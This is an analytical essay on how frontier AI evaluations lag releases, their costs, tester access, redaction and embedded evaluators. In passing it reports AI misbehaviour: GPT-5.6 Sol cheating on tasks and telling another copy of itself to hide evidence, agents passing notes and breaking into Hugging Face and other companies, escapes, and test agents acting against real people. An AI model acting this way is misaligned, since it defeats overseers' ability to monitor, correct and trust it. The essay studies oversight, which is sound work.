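Real models differ much less in persuasiveness than campaigns differ in reach. The most persuasive frontier model in the 2025 experiments moved opinion only about 1.4 times as far as the least persuasive one. As an invented example, suppose a campaign wants to influence 10 million voters. If 1% of them talk to its chatbot and the chatbot changes the votes of 3% of those, it changes 3,000 votes. A model twice as persuasive would change 6,000, but getting 10% of voters to talk to the original model would change 30,000.

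The harm would also build up slowly. Evaluators know a model can carry out a cyberattack as soon as it does so, but they cannot tell from any single conversation that an electorate has become badly misinformed. The effects of one conversation fade, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would renew them or add to them.

Developers could define a threshold that is easier to test, such as being more persuasive than human experts. But models had crossed that threshold in text conversations by the spring of 2026, and no severe harm has obviously followed, so a precise threshold can still be set at the wrong level.

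### Usage rules or a severe risk?

The importance of reach supports OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion through usage rules and monitoring after release. Through monitoring, a company can notice a customer running 100,000 political conversations, which a test before release cannot predict. If leading models are already about equally persuasive, holding one back would also achieve little.

Usage rules work only if models and staff enforce them. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of clearly harmful positions, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all such requests, including some about mass murder. The tests measured whether the models would try to persuade, not whether the attempts worked, and newer models have replaced all three. But Google,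 the only one of the three companies with a manipulation threshold, had the most compliant model, so a threshold does not guarantee good safeguards.

The rules also do nothing about people who run open models themselves, or about a developer that uses its own model to promote its interests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could tilt public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Outsiders would need to test the models to notice this.

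Regular testing seems worthwhile even without a threshold that can block a release. Online experiments cost far less than laboratory trials, and they could show when a new version has become more persuasive or less accurate. The case for a threshold that triggers costly precautions is weaker, at least for mass persuasion, because nobody can yet say what level of ability would justify them.

The case for concern is stronger when a model needs to persuade only a few people, such as the staff who audit it or control its access. The number of people it can reach then hardly matters, and one success could be enough. The human studies described here do not test this threat, because their participants were strangers who talked to a model for a few minutes, mostly about politics. An engineer, by contrast, might work with the same model every day for months.

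## How late evaluation results arrive

By the time evaluators published many of the results described so far, developers had already released newer models. People who say that testing is too slow may have any of four delays in mind:

- late publication, when results about a model come out only after its release
- outdated subjects, when a new study describes a model that already has a better successor
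- internal use, when a company's staff work with a model before any outsider has tested it
- outgrown tests, when results arrive promptly but the tests are too easy for the newest models

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, and outside partners got access in a limited release on 7 April. METR published a time horizon for an early version on 8 May, 73 days after wide staff use began and 31 days after the limited release.

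### METR's publication record

METR logs the date it added each model to its time-horizon page. Comparing these dates with the developers' release dates gives the delay for 19 models.

| Model | Release | METR's result | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
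| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
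| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (limited release) | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 |

The log dates GPT-5's entry 6 August, the day before the model's release, but METR's separate report is dated 7 August, so the table counts the delay as zero. The table omits a June 2025 entry for DeepSeek-V3 and some Qwen models because the entry does not identify the versions.

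The median delay is 15 days overall, but it rose from one day for the 11 models METR added up to November 2025 to about 34 days for the eight it added afterwards. METR was revising its task set that winter and released the new version on 29 January 2026. It added Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 within a week of that, so the revision may explain part of their long delays. Without those two models, the later median is still 28 days.

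METR also had a backlog of models to evaluate. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, quotes METR as saying that it was still evaluating other recent models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, but METR's result for Gemini 3 Pro came 46 days after its result for Opus 4.5.

The median also leaves out models that METR had not measured. In August 2026, the log's latest entry was still from 8 May, and METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. Counting those three as slower than the typical model raises the median to 20 days. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. The next major update, by Kinniment and colleagues, appeared on 20 November,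 196 days after the May entry, though METR published separate reports on two models in between.

The table may overstate some delays, because METR sometimes announces results elsewhere first. The page went live on 6 February 2026, so METR must have published earlier results in some other form. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to announcements on the social network X as well as to the page. For other models, the table may understate the wait for a sound figure, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements on 3 March 2026. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore took 26 days to arrive, not 15.

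### Does early access explain the same-day results?

OpenAI made all four models with a delay of zero and worked with METR on the evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluation reports since 2023 and marks each as a partnership with the developer or as having no company involvement. The reports on o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were all partnerships. METR also published its reports on two earlier OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4.5, on release day, and those were partnerships too.

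A partnership with the developer does not guarantee a prompt result. METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a partnership, came out 39 days after the model's release. Its report on GPT-4o came out after 86 days, and its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 132. Readers can't tell from the partnership label when METR got access, because a developer can cooperate with an evaluation that starts after release.

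Access before release seems close to necessary for a result within a day or two. An evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, so it could hardly have started on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at release and finished the next day. The same reasoning applies to Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, although none of the three appears in the list of partnership reports. OpenAI's next three models in the table, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, are also missing from that list, but METR took between 15 and 55 days to publish results for them. A tester with early access still needs available staff and permission to publish.

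METR may finish its work days before a confidential model's release and then have to wait to publish, so the public record cannot show a delay shorter than zero. METR (2026) gives the clearest description of such an arrangement, from its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a second version that METR calls "railfree", and to the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

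METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol promptly but could not give a reliable time horizon. The model cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, and the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
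| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model could not fully automate AI research. That may be enough to decide whether to release a model, but it relies on the developer's figures and assumes that the new model is not a sudden jump in capability.

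A developer may have evaluation results when it decides to release a model, even if they are published later. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026 but published its report in December. It found that an early version would help people evade the screening of DNA orders, and OpenAI learned of this in time to correct the model.

Cyber results can be late as well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published the model's Zero Energy results 89 days later. The same report covered GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released only about two weeks before the report came out.

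### Studies of models that have been replaced

An evaluation that arrives promptly can also go out of date quickly. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro after 93 days, and METR's result for the older model was available for only the last 16 days. Evaluators cannot always retest old models with better methods. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

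Academic research has a similar problem on a much larger scale. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Where it had the data, it compared the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's capability index. The median gap was 10.45 points and was widening by 4.07 points a year.

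On this index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scores 149.9. At that pace, 10.45 points is roughly a year of progress. This conversion is crude because Opus was Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, so some of the difference reflects size rather than time.

The figure of 10.45 also depends heavily on estimated test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text give a test date, and *Frontier Lag* had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model scored on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months on the same crude conversion. If the estimated dates are too late, the study compared many papers with models that did not yet exist at the time of testing. But researchers who report their test dates may be more careful to choose a recent model, so the true gap for the whole literature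 could lie between the two figures.

Part of the gap arises because researchers often test a cheap model when its maker already offers a better one, for example GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Faster publication would not fix this. Like delay, though, it can mislead readers. About half of the papers' abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general, so a reader may take a failure by a small, old model as a limit of the technology.

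In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 medical publications from January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 with enough information, they calculated the time from the release of the newest model named in the paper to the paper's publication. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the beginning of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the spring of 2026.

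Bin Tareaf and colleagues warn against attributing the whole increase to slower research. Once a developer stops updating a family of models, it gets one quarter older every quarter, so the average lag would rise even if researchers worked as fast as ever. They calculated that if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Researchers did move to newer models, but this offset only about 56% of the ageing.

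The way the study identifies models may inflate the lag it measures. It groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, and 2,070 papers in this group had a median lag of eight quarters. OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT many times, so a recent paper that mentions only ChatGPT may have tested a newer model. But the lag also rose, though more slowly, among papers that named a model family still receiving updates in 2024 or later.

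Randomised trials were especially far behind. The median trial tested a model 21 months old, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found little evidence that the gap arose because trials are slow. Of the trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. That comparison includes only 22 trials, so it cannot rule out that the trial process adds a delay of a month or so.

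Neither study covers dangerous-capability tests specifically. Evaluators who run these tests usually choose the newest models they can get, so the typical gap is probably smaller. The gap can still be long for the slowest kinds of test. In December 2026, Active Site's study was still the best evidence from a laboratory trial, and the models it had tested were about 18 months old. Those models were current when Active Site chose them, so the age of the evidence comes from the time and effort that such a trial takes.

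### What a delay costs

One way to express the cost of a delay is to estimate how much the best models improve while people wait. If the time horizon doubles every *D* days, then over a delay of *L* days it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

METR's original task set gave a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024. At that rate, the 55-day delay for GPT-5.2 corresponds to growth by a factor of 2^(55/109), or about 1.4. METR's revised tasks gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for models released since 2023.

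| Delay | Doubling every 131 days | Every 109 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (the median) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 55 days (GPT-5.2) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 77 days (Gemini 3 Pro) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 196 days (between METR's May and November updates) | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

These factors describe progress at the frontier, not an error in the late result. METR's figure for GPT-5.2 was as accurate on day 55 as it would have been on day 1, but it could mislead someone who uses it to judge what the best current model can do. Suppose a company requires stronger precautions at a time horizon of 16 hours, and a newly published result puts the best tested model at 12 hours. If the result is 55 days late, the trend suggests that the best model now available is at about 17 hours and already needs the stronger precautions.

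The effect of a one- or two-month delay is small compared with the uncertainty in a single measurement. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of about 11. The doubling time is much more certain. Changing it by 10%, which is more than ErnestScribbler found in any version of the analysis, would move the factor of 1.4 only to between 1.37 and 1.48. After a short delay, adjusting an old result for the trend may therefore be nearly as good as running a new test.

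The adjustment fails when a model departs from the trend. Nobody could have used the previous model's score and the time elapsed to predict Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting software flaws. Developers most need early warning of sudden improvements like this one.

The same factor can also represent different gains in ability. If the long tasks that now separate the best models include an easy stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found among shorter tasks, a factor of 1.4 could represent very little progress. The formula also applies only to abilities with a measured doubling time. AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, which gives a factor of about 1.3 for a 55-day delay, but no comparable estimate exists for how much models help a novice in a laboratory.

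### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, developers published several of their own evaluation reports well after releasing the models, even though they have a model before anyone else does and ought to be the quickest source.

| Model or product | First release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February, 23 days later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, 22 days later |
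| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August, 42 days later |

Google said that the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need its own card because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI published the card for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, as it extended access from its most expensive subscription to other paying customers. xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said soon after Grok 4's release that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not yet public. METR published its time horizon for Grok 4 a month before xAI published its card.

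OpenAI's reason for GPT-4.1 is the most defensible of these, because a model weaker than those already assessed adds little danger. But outsiders still have to accept OpenAI's judgement of which models count as frontier models. Google's reason is weaker, because a label such as "experimental" does not change what a model can do, and people outside the company were already using the model.

California's publication deadline, in force since January 2026, makes such explanations harder to give. A company can still affect the publication date by deciding which models the rule covers and what counts as a release.

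### Internal use before release

The public rarely learns when a company's staff started using a model. Mythos Preview was in widespread internal use for 42 days before its limited release. OpenAI was already monitoring GPT-6 Astra's internal tool use on 7 August 2026, 27 days before release, so staff had been using the model for at least that long. Two models are too few to show what is typical, and the companies may have held both back for longer than usual because of the models' cyber abilities.

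During this period, a model may have fewer safeguards than the public version. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) describes a September briefing in which Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing. Chan also suggested that the evaluations published at release may not represent how the companies had used the models. Chan did not tie the lack of testing to a particular incident.

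Several incidents in 2026 nevertheless happened before or outside any public release, so an evaluation published on release day would have come too late to prevent them. According to Gioino, Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three companies during testing, while running without the monitoring and filters used in the public versions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been passing notes to one another for months. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

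Companies can reply that internal use exposes a model to fewer people, whom they have vetted and can supervise. This is a good answer to the risk of misuse by strangers, but a much weaker one to the risk that a model acts on its own, since a company may give a model more computing power and wider access internally than any customer gets.

Internal use can also produce evidence that no test before release would provide. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, found cases of misbehaviour and shared them with METR. In some, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour. It added that later models that seemed better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection, and that outsiders could not check this without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

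Outside reviews of models in internal use have so far come late. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. Those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. At METR's doubling time of 109 days, the time horizon of the best models could double during such a delay. METR's companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October came out the same day, so its findings were at most five weeks old. METR had extensive access to company data for both studies, so access alone does not explain the difference in delay.

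## Testers' time, money and access

A METR time horizon is based on about 1,000 test runs, which in theory take about a day. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because staff also have to prepare the model and check the results.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR begins by connecting to the new model and learning how it behaves. For an unreleased model, staff must set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For a model with public weights, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and doesn't store METR's private tasks.

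Staff then work on elicitation with a small "dev set" of tasks. They choose a scaffold and fix failures caused by the set-up rather than the model. They score the model on a separate, larger set, since tuning the scaffold on the scored tasks could inflate the result.

METR runs the model on each scored task six times, with limits on tokens and time. It often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards, staff check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the final scores. Skipping this review could make the result badly wrong, because the estimate for a model that cheats often, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, depends heavily on how METR counts the cheating.

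More computers would speed up the runs but not the work of reading the logs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe software that spreads an evaluation over hundreds of virtual machines and cuts the running time from weeks to hours. Their 21,730 runs produced logs of 2.5 billion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 60 working years to read them. Much of the text probably repeats, because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step, but even a tenth of it would take six years. Testers therefore depend on software to pick out what people should read, and they can miss anything it doesn't flag.

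### How a backlog forms

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. A single team testing them in sequence, at one to two weeks each, would need four to eight weeks. At the slower pace, it would end up a week behind even if it tested no other company's models.

Suppose that developers release *r* models a week and that each evaluation takes one team *w* weeks. The team finishes 1/*w* models a week, so if *r* is larger than 1/*w*, the queue grows each week by

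*r* − 1/*w*

If one model is released each week and a team takes two weeks to evaluate each one, the team's queue grows by one model every two weeks. The first model, released at the start of week 1, has a result by the end of week 2. The eighth is released at the end of week 7, but the team does not finish evaluating it until the end of week 16, nine weeks after its release. It spends seven of those weeks waiting in the queue.

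Models can queue for testing even when a team could keep up on average, because releases come in clusters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a frontier model between 18 and 24 November 2025. METR had a result for OpenAI's model on release day but took weeks to produce results for the other two.

Testers can shorten the queue by running several evaluations at once, starting before release or skipping models. METR prioritizes evaluations that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves the public without results for some widely used models.

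Other projects compete for testers' time. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's study of AI research at Anthropic occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or roughly 28 person-weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data.

### What testing costs

Kapoor and colleagues did 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of those benchmarks at roughly $800.

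Evaluation costs vary widely. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running one frontier model on the GAIA tasks can cost $2,829 before discounts for reused text. The article also describes a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33. A tester who tries several set-ups may therefore pay far more than the price of the cheapest one suggests.

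Long cyber tasks are even more expensive. A thousand runs on AISI's Zero Energy network would cost about $429,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median cost per solution. Testers can therefore afford many repeats of short tasks but only a few of the long ones that best distinguish the strongest models.

Human baselines add to the cost of building a test. Suppose testers pay three experts $100 an hour each to attempt every task. An eight-hour task would cost $2,400 to time, and a 40-hour task would cost $12,000. Testers can reuse these times for every later model, but as models improve, testers need longer tasks, which cost proportionally more to time.

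Money does not seem to be METR's main constraint. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, around seven times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. It still has to hire and train people who can recognise a misleading result. A university group with a few thousand dollars to spend may be unable to afford even the computing for a test.

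### How much access testers get

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things an outside tester needs from a developer: access to the model, information about it and time. They propose three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
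| AL1 | "Black-box": testers send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": testers also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | "White-box": testers can examine all the model's internal workings and fine-tune it | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

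Charnock and colleagues intend the levels to clarify the European Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that involves. They match AL1 to the Code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. The matching is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

Deeper access can improve a test. Testers who can see word probabilities know how close a model came to another answer, which makes results less dependent on chance. Information about a company's own tests can help outsiders find what its staff overlooked. With more time and context, testers can also rerun surprising results and correct any exaggerated findings.

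Testers without access before release have to use the public product with its safeguards in place. The product's request limits may also keep them from doing enough runs for a statistically sound result.

Testers get anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days, and Charnock and colleagues say outsiders usually get days rather than weeks. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. The next month, Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later, Anthropic gave AISI no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. These cases involve different companies and testers, so they do not establish a steady decline. But METR could not complete its normal process in less than a week, and in that time a single broken task or faulty connection could leave a tester with no result.

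### Why companies set limits

Companies have good reasons not to give every tester full access. Someone who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge would help criminals if it leaked. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design. Testers who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

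Testers can be attacked too, so the worry about leaks is more than theoretical. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Outside tests also take up staff time at the company, because employees have to set up secure connections, supervise the work and answer questions. The tests can delay a release too, and this is probably the hardest objection to overcome, because a company that waits an extra month may lose customers to a rival.

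Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts that close automatically, secure reading rooms and a staff member who coordinates the evaluation. They suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already invite outside tests that no law requires. That argument is weak because those tests usually involve limited access for a short time, so they suggest only that companies find such limited arrangements worthwhile.

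### Confidentiality and redaction

A tester who signs a confidentiality agreement may learn more than it can publish. For example, Lucas Sato, one of METR's authors, explained that its GPT-5 evaluation left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. These omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

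In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic had published the report with some passages removed. METR (2025) saw additional non-public evidence and judged the removals justified on balance.

METR also makes concessions to keep companies willing to cooperate. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Participants could withdraw quietly, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out unsupported claims is good practice, but the lack of comparisons makes it harder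 for readers to tell which company is most careful.

The most serious redactions so far came in METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the company gave METR data on training, computing power and internal models' scores, along with forecasts for a future model. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

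METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. Anthropic does not appear to have used its redaction rights to hide bad news, since a companion METR review, published under similar terms, included the conclusion that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

The redactions made METR's reasoning harder for outsiders to check. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts could have helped most with that kind of evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, a question on which forecasts differ widely. The redactions didn't delay publication much, since METR published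 a week after it finished its work at Anthropic.

Anthropic's reason is a serious one, even though secrecy also protects its business. If the evidence explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help rivals do so, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. Letting several independent groups see the evidence in confidence would allow more scrutiny without revealing the evidence to competitors, but the public would still have to trust those groups.

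### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to embed some outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

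Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it for money. METR is less financially dependent on the companies it assesses than a paid contractor would be. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though companies give it access and free tokens. METR still needs the companies' permission to continue, so it remains under some pressure to stay on good terms with them.

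OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later the company's monitoring |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
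| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Problems that arise during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

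Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

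Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee could therefore learn of a danger while only OpenAI's staff are using a model, but the public could not hear of it from Transluce until after release. An arrangement like this can still shorten the public's wait for results once a model is released.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that the company would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's access programme does not meet the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from safety researchers. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White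 House Accord, which Mowshowitz accepts is plausible. The accord and Altman's pledge set different standards, so the programme may meet the accord's but not the pledge's.

Earlier work suggests that testers with inside access can find weaknesses that a test of the public product would miss. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities in both. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic reviews of a whole company are a more promising way to assess the risk of misbehaviour than reports on single models at release. One review can also cover several models, so the work need not grow with every release.

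But embedded evaluators will not clear the backlog of capability tests. OpenAI's first assessments focus on how models behave and how well the company controls them. They will not measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon, and they use some of the few experts who could run capability tests.

### When testing itself becomes unsafe

Several times in 2026, AI models acted outside their test environments in ways their operators had not intended. The Hugging Face break-in involved OpenAI's models, but such incidents also happened outside companies. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, disclosed that agents in one of the institute's cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

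AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several teams then worked on security with help from NCSC. They tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how they design them. AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October.

The pause lasted about eight weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during it. AISI has not said whether its Zero Energy test was one of those it paused. If it was, the pause could account for about four weeks of the 89 days between Astra's release and the test's result.

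Some drawbacks of making tests safer are permanent. Live monitoring takes staff and computing power, and tighter controls can make a test less realistic, since a real attacker can use the internet freely. A model might then score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. It is reasonable to accept less realism when the alternative is endangering people outside the test, but testers should allow for it when they interpret a model's failure.

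### Do outside findings change what companies do?

More access would achieve little if companies ignored the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to such results. Casper, Singh and their co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, they classed 211 as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could point to a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

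Of those 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

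The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because they may fix a problem without announcing it or crediting the tester. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, the share without a response would fall to 43%. Outsiders can't tell how close that is to the truth, and they can't check fixes that companies keep secret.

Companies sometimes act on what outside testers find. SecureBio's early tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, led OpenAI to correct the model before release. A company has much less reason to fix a model it is about to replace, so late testing, rather than indifference, may explain some of the companies' failures to respond.

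Casper also co-wrote the proposal for the three access levels, and both works favour stronger rights for outside testers. The Belfer Center study compares AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up would make companies act more consistently. A modest version would require companies to reply publicly to each serious finding, even if only to explain why no change was needed. Outsiders could then tell which findings a company had rejected and which it had ignored.

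## Tests that models outgrow, cheat on or recognise

Even with enough staff, time and access, testers can get a score that means little if the test is too easy for the model or the model finds a way to cheat. In May 2026, 99 days after releasing its revised task set, METR warned that the set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### What happens near the top of a test

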